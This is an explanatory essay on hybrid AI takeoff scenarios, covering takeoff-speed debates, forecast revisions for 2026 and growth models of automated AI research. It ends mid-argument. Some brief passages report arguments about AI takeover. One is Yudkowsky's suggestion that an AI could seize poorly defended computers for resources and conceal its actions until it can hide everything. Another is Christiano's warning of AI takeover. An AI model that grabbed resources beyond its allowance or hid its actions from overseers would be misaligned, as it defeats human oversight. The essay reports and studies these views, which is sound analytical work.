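# Hybrid AI takeoff outcomes and which strategies hold up in them

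## The standard scenarios and what a hybrid outcome is

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long that period will last or who will hold power at the end, so people who plan for advanced AI usually work from scenarios. These differ mainly in how fast AI improves, whether one actor ends up dominant or several remain, and whether developers publish their models for anyone to run or keep them private.

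In practice, the answers tend to come in standard combinations. In one familiar scenario, a single secretive project builds a machine that improves itself within days and leaves every rival behind. In another, AI spreads through the economy over decades, and many companies and countries share the technology. The textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* gives the usual pairing, in which a fast takeoff and a monopoly over AI development each make it more likely that one AI gains lasting power over all other AIs and humans, while decentralized development makes it less likely. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) still sorts the future into two types, one with a single controlling AI and one with some kind of equilibrium among many.

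Which plans make sense depends on which of these packages occurs. Kaj Sotala noted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that if a very fast takeoff is possible, it becomes much more important to get an AI's values right at the first attempt. A plan that relies on learning from early mistakes needs a slower takeoff. But the features in a package don't have to occur together. A hybrid outcome combines features from different standard scenarios, at the same time or one after another. For example, research could be very fast inside a few laboratories while the economy outside changes slowly.

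### Speed, jumps and feedback loops

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many writers still use these durations. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to pass laws and engineers time to test each stronger system before building the next, while one lasting a few hours would leave time for neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, keeps Bostrom's categories and cautions that human-level AI could arrive soon and still be followed by a gradual takeoff.

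Behind the durations lies a simple model, which Katja Grace set out for a reading group on the book in *Superintelligence 6*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. A feedback loop can start from there, because a smarter system applies more effort to improving itself. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace did not find the argument convincing, and especially doubted the step from heavy investment in a project to crossover.

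A self-improvement loop can run quickly or slowly. Suppose optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a doubling time that could be a week or a decade. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly, even though the system is doing all the work itself. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls or optimization power rises faster than intelligence.

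A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Grace measures its size in years of past progress. If test scores had been rising by two points a year and a single new system adds twenty, the discontinuity is ten years. Progress can be extremely fast without a discontinuity if the trend was already steep.

Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth distinguish jumps in AI progress from self-improvement loops in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk. In their model, a jump can occur without self-improvement. It can come from a last missing component that makes the rest of a system work, or from a hardware overhang, meaning that enough suitable chips already exist to run the first human-level AI immediately in many copies or at high speed. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress until the growth curve is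 nearly vertical, can begin after a period of slower growth, without a break in the trend.

Some writers define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. A takeoff that lasts a few years can be slow by this measure, although Bostrom would call it moderate. The two definitions differ much more if laboratories go from human-level AI to superintelligence in days but world output never doubles within a year. Bostrom would call that a fast takeoff, while by the economic measure no takeoff has happened at all. The dispute over "slow" and "fast" is therefore partly about whether to track AI capabilities or economic output. In *Soft-hard takeoff*, Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki on the subject, similarly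 suspects that the two camps may differ less about the speed of takeoff than about how strange the world becomes beforehand.

### One dominant actor or several

In a unipolar outcome, one actor (a state, a company or an AI system) ends up dominant, while in a multipolar outcome several comparable actors remain. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, defines the multipolar case as one in which no single agent takes over the world, and notes that people might deliberately bring it about for safety.

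The concept of a decisive strategic advantage links takeoff speed to power. It means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses to. Bostrom describes it as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, pointed out that a holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use such an advantage, or might try and fail. A world can therefore stay multipolar even if someone holds a decisive strategic advantage for a time.

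*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a democratic world republic with great variety inside it would all qualify. The term is broader than the unipolar outcome defined above, because states could form a singleton by agreement without any of them having won. This distinction affects how one judges a strategy, since a treaty body that can stop an arms race and a company that can overrule every government both solve the coordination problem but put very different people in charge.

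### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot take back the copies afterwards, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them and usually sells access to the model as a service. Some models are unreleased, meaning the developer uses them internally and has not offered them to the public in any form.

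Openness covers more than weights. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A company can publish its weights but not its training data, or explain its safety methods in detail but keep its weights private. Practice has also varied over time. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, open approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017, when Google researchers shared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

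Openness in AI development can favor either a multipolar or a unipolar outcome. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers can work near the frontier, which makes it harder for one of them to monopolize the benefits. It also makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work without losing the lead. But Bostrom described a case in which openness would raise the chance that a small group captures the future. Suppose that plenty of hardware is already available and that one final insight sets off an intelligence explosion. If all the earlier ideas are public, a small group needs to supply only that insight.

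### Mixed views in the existing debate

Well-known thinkers on takeoff already combine features from different standard scenarios. Rice's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* records how five of them would answer four questions. The five are Christiano, Kokotajlo, the early AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, and the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects a network of specialized AI services instead of one general agent. The question marks are Rice's.

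| View | Major changes before the critical threshold? | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | One winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Only Yudkowsky's row matches the classic fast package. Christiano expects the feedback loop but neither the jump nor the single winner. Kokotajlo's row differs from Christiano's only in the last column, where it has a single winner despite continuous progress. Rice adds that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and that the row should be split. Kokotajlo has since withdrawn a key step in the argument for this combination, but not the claim that it could happen. Hanson's position is a different hybrid, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes as an economy that doubles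 every few weeks or months, with no intelligence explosion, no jump, and AI spread among many comparable systems.

The table has two weaknesses. First, Rice counts a discontinuity only when one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, so a jump involves concentration by definition. If a discontinuity is defined relative to the trend instead, three rivals could make the same jump in the same month. Second, the last column combines having a decisive advantage with a unipolar outcome, though the advantage may not lead to that outcome.

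Rice also doubts that Kokotajlo's combination is stable, because an actor that gained a decisive advantage without a large lead in AI could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. That may well be right, but the outcome would still be a hybrid. Progress would be gradual until an actor gained the advantage and abrupt after that, so a government waiting for the jump as its warning would see it too late.

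### Three ways for an outcome to be hybrid

An outcome can be hybrid because AI research, the use of AI in ordinary firms, power plant construction and lawmaking move at different speeds, and those speeds also vary by country. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds public reaction as a cause. It argues that geopolitical competition, fragmented institutions and open conflict over AI make branching, multi-speed futures more likely than one smooth path, with backlash and legal constraint on some branches and a gradual loss of human control on others.

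Power can also be concentrated to different degrees among chipmakers, model developers, the states that govern them, and users. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers extreme cases in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, a single company or one person. One of these can happen without the others. If five evenly matched developers were all in one country, the industry would be multipolar, but that country could still dominate all other states. These groups also affect one another. Bostrom observed that once algorithms are public, developers differ mainly in their access to computing power and data. Openness among developers can therefore strengthen whoever controls the chips.

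Finally, the scenario can change over time. According to a reader's summary from 2020, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows for a multipolar world that later goes through a second technological transition, large enough to give one of the AI systems a decisive strategic advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* treats the period of rapidly shifting power between nations as unstable, and expects it to end in a unipolar order, a multipolar order or an existential catastrophe. A multipolar world probably becomes unipolar more easily than the reverse. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever, since it could use surveillance and other security technology to suppress challengers, and nothing comparable protects a balance among rivals. Several strong competitors early in a takeoff are therefore weak evidence that several will remain at the end.

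### Four test cases

Four mixtures serve as test cases for the strategies examined in later sections.

1. Fast research, slow adoption. A few laboratories speed up AI research many times over, while firms, governments and households take up the results at a much slower pace. The abilities that exist inside the laboratories run far ahead of those in use outside.

2. Gradual progress, one winner. AI improves continuously for years, without any jump that would alert the rest of the world. One actor nevertheless ends up dominant.

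3. Many rivals, shared foundations. Several developers compete but depend on one supplier, or many products on the market turn out to be copies of a few models. A cut in supply, or a flaw in a model that they have in common, can then affect all of them at once.

4. Closed leaders, open followers. The most capable models are closed or unreleased, and open-weight models reach the same level some months later. A dangerous ability is at first in few hands, and afterwards in the hands of anyone with the hardware to run it.

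The cases can occur together. Several laboratories could race ahead of a slow economy while all buying chips from one company, with open-weight models six months behind them. One of the laboratories could still pull away in the end. One case can also change how much another matters. If research runs ten times faster, six months brings five years of progress at the old pace, so the same delay between closed and open models leaves a much larger gap in ability.

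## What the takeoff debates predicted and what has happened

The standard scenarios come largely from a few debates that predate today's AI systems. The participants explained their reasoning in detail, so readers can check each claim against events up to late 2026.

### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that its makers would leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for such a sudden rise.

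Yudkowsky's case starts from feedback, which he illustrated in his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* by comparing two ways of investing in bonds. An investor who holds a fixed amount earns returns that grow linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate of return. An investor who puts the returns into more bonds gets dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human brains have so far improved technology while staying much the same themselves, whereas an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He expected this process either to run out quickly or to explode, because a smooth, moderate takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

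One reader objected that the equation doesn't support this split, since m can take any value. That is correct, so the prediction of speed has to rest on Yudkowsky's other arguments. One is that an AI could suddenly gain resources. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors improves so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, every later improvement would also run on all of that computing power. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. He also took chimpanzees, which share about 95% of human DNA but have nothing like human technology, as slight evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI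 theory as human researchers do, and declined to make numerical predictions about its course.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build ever better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

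Hanson also said that the winner of a technology race may pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if earlier wins help it win again. Leaked information, shared standards and firms' dependence on one another keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added another, which is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own next round of work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether one project can improve itself faster than others can copy it.

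Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's expected AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, which fits how widely he expects the gains to spread but not how fast he expects the economy to grow. In a later restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy's doubling time to fall from about fifteen years to months within roughly a decade, at some point in the next few centuries. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, put the chance of a single AI secretly improving itself and turning against its owners at much less than one percent, because this would require an advance that is unusually large, broadly useful and long kept secret, and each of these traits is rare.

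### Economic effects first, or none until the end

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that growth will eventually become explosive, but expects AI to change the world a great deal before that. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much growth and military power. This argument leads to the economic test described earlier, in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling. The version that AI Impacts quotes adds that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers work on AI's usefulness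 all the time, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky granted that there are always precursors, but denied that they have proportionate effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the same pile was almost critical and produced no useful power. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in computer Go. Some thresholds are strategic. He argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does will wait to act until it can hide everything. Other thresholds are institutional, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes most of the time. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until the world ends abruptly. Slow adoption is therefore part of the classic fast-takeoff view, at least until an AI is powerful enough to get around the institutions in its way.

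A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test may still give little economic warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, AI output in successive years might be 1/81, 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and 3. Total output then grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% a year. It almost doubles over the first four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling, making the takeoff slow by this test. Yet a government that waited until growth was clearly abnormal would have about two years before the economy began doubling annually.

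### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks step by step, including the parts of AI research that people still do, which will speed up that research. The resulting feedback loop runs through the whole research process, with its many tools and people, and doesn't require a single AI that rewrites itself.

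In this model, companies keep AI development separate from use. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need machinery for designing new AIs. Agents are one kind of product among many. Drexler expected AI services at a superintelligent level to exist before any self-transforming agent. By then there would be little reason to build such an agent, because services that develop new services would already provide what it had to offer. He still saw risks, since services could strengthen malicious users and make dangerous agents easier to build. His follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applied the same framework to large language models.

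### How the claims have fared

AI did become widely useful long before it could replace its own developers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The update, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, also added Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the data on how long a coding task AI can complete. It found that the new models continued the same fast trend. Three leading companies were advancing together, as Hanson's account of leaks and copying would suggest.

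Hanson and Drexler did worse on generality. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expected intelligence to progress through lots of little things, as industry does. Drexler thought the best way to get broad abilities was to combine well-focused ones. But the leading coding systems of 2026 are general models that also translate, write and answer questions. Companies sell agents as products, as Drexler expected, but they also use them for AI research, so the line he drew between AI products and the systems that drive AI progress has blurred.

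In 2026, AI was speeding up AI research while human researchers were still in charge. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate the research acceleration caused by AI itself at 1.7x, based on measurements the evaluation group METR made at Anthropic. Drexler's account of step-by-step automation describes this stage well but barely covers what happens once people are no longer needed.

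The economic predictions are still unresolved. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even ten times that revenue would be about 0.2% of output. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but no plausible correction would raise growth to the roughly 19% a year needed for world output to double in four years.

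| Claim | Who made it | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is widely useful before it is superhuman at most tasks | Christiano, Hanson, Drexler | Borne out | Claude Code's revenue (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
| Several developers stay close together on the way | Hanson, Christiano | Borne out | Models from three companies on one trend (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
| One project leaves the rest behind once its AI can do AI theory | Yudkowsky | Undecided | AI cannot yet replace a whole research staff (Lifland and colleagues) |
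| Broad ability comes from combining specialised systems | Hanson, Drexler | Contradicted | General models lead in coding (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
| AI speeds up AI research gradually, with people still involved | Drexler, Christiano | Borne out | AI-caused acceleration of 1.7x (Lifland and colleagues) |
| The feedback loop becomes explosive | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Undecided | Forecast for 2027, not yet observed (Lifland and colleagues) |
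| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Undecided | Neither has happened; AI revenue is far too small (Lifland and Kokotajlo) |
| World output stays on trend until the end | Yudkowsky | Undecided | On trend so far, but the end is the point in dispute (Yudkowsky and Christiano) |

No one's predictions have all come true. Hanson was right about close competition and wrong about how general the systems would be. Drexler described the automation of research well, but not the models that carry it out. None of Christiano's predictions in the table has failed, but his most distinctive one, about output, is untested. The single project Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared, but his expectation that institutions would hold back the economic effects looks reasonable so far.

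The score is also somewhat biased toward the gradual views, because their proponents made many predictions about the years before superhuman AI, which are the only years we have seen. Yudkowsky's boldest claims concern what happens after an AI can do AI theory, so a run of smooth years is only weak evidence against him. The evidence from 2026 fits a mixture in which research speeds up continuously inside several companies while the economy barely responds. That mixture could still lead to any of the outcomes the four of them described.

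### One forecast and its revisions

General positions like these rarely come with dates, but the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does. In it, a leading company called "OpenBrain" has rivals three to nine months behind, and OpenBrain's AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues have kept a public record of how their views changed. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

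In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They compared each quantity's actual change with its predicted change, and put overall progress at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. A plain mean over individual predictions gave 75% instead. The pace varied widely between quantities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. The speedup that AI gave to AI research was behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. With more data, they raised their own estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July, and by August they were giving a range of 70–90%.

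Their expected dates moved more than the grades did. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These were the median dates of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland:

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
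| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both moved well past the scenario's date of 2027 and then back towards it. New data explain only part of the April change. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, so they shortened their estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

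A simple formula from August shows how much depends on such judgments. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

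With other equally available estimates of current uplift and doubling time, the same formula gives either 2027 or 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in a survey, and such surveys yielded an estimated doubling time of about 3.5 months. With those figures, the wait is only nine months. A METR experiment found an uplift as low as 1.04x, though METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04x, with Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, the wait is almost four years.

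The largest shift came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues concluded that an AI-caused acceleration of 1.7x was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, reality had been behind the scenario on this same measure. Less than three months before November, the chance of reaching that level by then was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

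They supported the new dates with several methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Much of this agreement rests on measurements and staff reports from one company, Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. One result also depended noticeably on a single extra input. The median date was February 2027 when they kept only the model runs that matched an acceleration of 1.7x in November, but it moved later when they also required 1.2x in May. They warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They could not say with confidence why the earlier model had been wrong.

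In the same month, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano also warned of a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. He is the best-known defender of a "slow" takeoff, but "slow" here means continuous progress, which can still be very fast. The warning fits less well with his old prediction about the economy. If AIs took over in 2027, they would do so before any four-year doubling of output, and the order of events would be closer to Yudkowsky's prediction.

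The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these updates but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and objected to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also suspected that many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If so, part of the November swing reflects when forecasters paid attention and is weak evidence of a sudden change in AI.

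### Planning around a moving date

A government that relied on Kokotajlo's median at the start of 2026 might have designed a programme to be ready by late 2029. Ten months later, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, which would make the programme about two years late. A government that adopted the November forecast and spent its whole budget on 2027 would risk having nothing left if AI reached that point later. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, and Lifland had given the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

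Switching to another forecast wouldn't solve the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. The review recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and deciding in advance which observations would force a reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

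A trigger of this kind avoids the need to guess a year, which is an advantage after a year like 2026, but it still depends on someone measuring the right thing. METR's best guess in November was that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. If a government had set its trigger at 2x, its officials could not have known whether progress had already passed it.

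## Takeoff speed as several rates that can diverge

A trigger set at 2x would track research inside one company. If Anthropic's researchers double their pace, it doesn't follow that the models on sale improve twice as fast, that firms use them twice as much, or that anyone builds power plants faster. "Takeoff speed" covers at least four rates:

- Research inside laboratories: how fast developers find better algorithms and train better models, including unreleased ones.
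- Capability of released models: how fast the best models open to the public improve.
- Adoption: how fast firms, governments and households put AI to use.
- Physical production: how fast the world builds chips, data centers, power plants and other physical goods.

These rates depend on one another. Laboratories develop and release models, customers pay to use them, and the money buys chips for more research. Todd (2026) calls this cycle a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But each step adds a delay. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm has to change how its staff work before it gains much from a new model. Making a chip takes about three months, as the engineer geohot points out in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026).

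Some earlier work already treated these rates separately. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds measured takeoff mainly by world output but also modeled software and hardware. In a framework like Davidson's, software can advance much faster than output, which stays near its old trend.

### The software feedback loop

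Let A be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much ability it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be its research effort. A standard growth model from economics gives the speed of improvement:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

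growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Software improves at a steady rate if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. In that case, software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort.

Once AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. If software that is twice as good gives a laboratory twice the research effort on the same chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ/β is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. When it is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and growth slows. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

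| λ | λ/β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the model must stop applying at some point, for example when software nears the best the hardware allows.

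The ratio determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but it doesn't rule out a large burst at the start. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. With λ at 0.3, a thousandfold jump in R would still make software improve about eight times faster at first (1000^0.3 ≈ 8). So a loop that fades in theory could still bring years of progress before it slows down.

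### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power, and better software doesn't by itself supply more chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If better software increases only the labor, R rises with the square root of A. Growth then accelerates only if λ/β is above 2, and the loop in the table's last row would fade.

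A stricter version of the objection holds that labor cannot replace experiments at all. In that case the slow part sets a ceiling for the whole job. If AI makes a share p of a job s times faster, the whole job runs faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 60% of the job runs ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if that 60% took no time, the factor would be only 2.5.

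One reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment, so the same chips can run more experiments. Laboratories can also try ideas on small models first, although the results don't always carry over to large ones. The share of the work that AI doesn't speed up can shrink too. If AI sped up 90% of the job tenfold, rather than only 60% of it, the whole job would run 5.3 times as fast. GovAI cites preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

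Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. To estimate the savings, Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that picks the best available idea with probability q and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas would work. Its chance of a good pick is q + (1 − q)r. If one idea in ten works, an agent with q = 0.9 finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast as one with q = 0.1. The advantage never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of q, however rare good ideas become.

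That ceiling can be high. In Luuk's simulations, the skilled agent finished up to 82 times faster than an agent that chose experiments almost at random. How much AI could gain therefore depends on how good human researchers already are at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured well.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice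 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that the score in Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

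The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison could be the misleading one.

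The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 makes its later speedup look larger. The industry as a whole had already sped up by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. That acceleration came before AI could do much research, so a near-doubling at Anthropic doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup there.

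METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7x from that guess. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was the biggest. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

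Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify this. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The published data are good evidence that progress on benchmarks sped up, but the claim that AI caused most of the speedup rests largely on METR's judgment.

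The uncertainty already affects Anthropic's own safety policy, which treats an AI-caused doubling in the pace of research as a threshold. In August 2026 the company published a report stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

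### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. By comparison, Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

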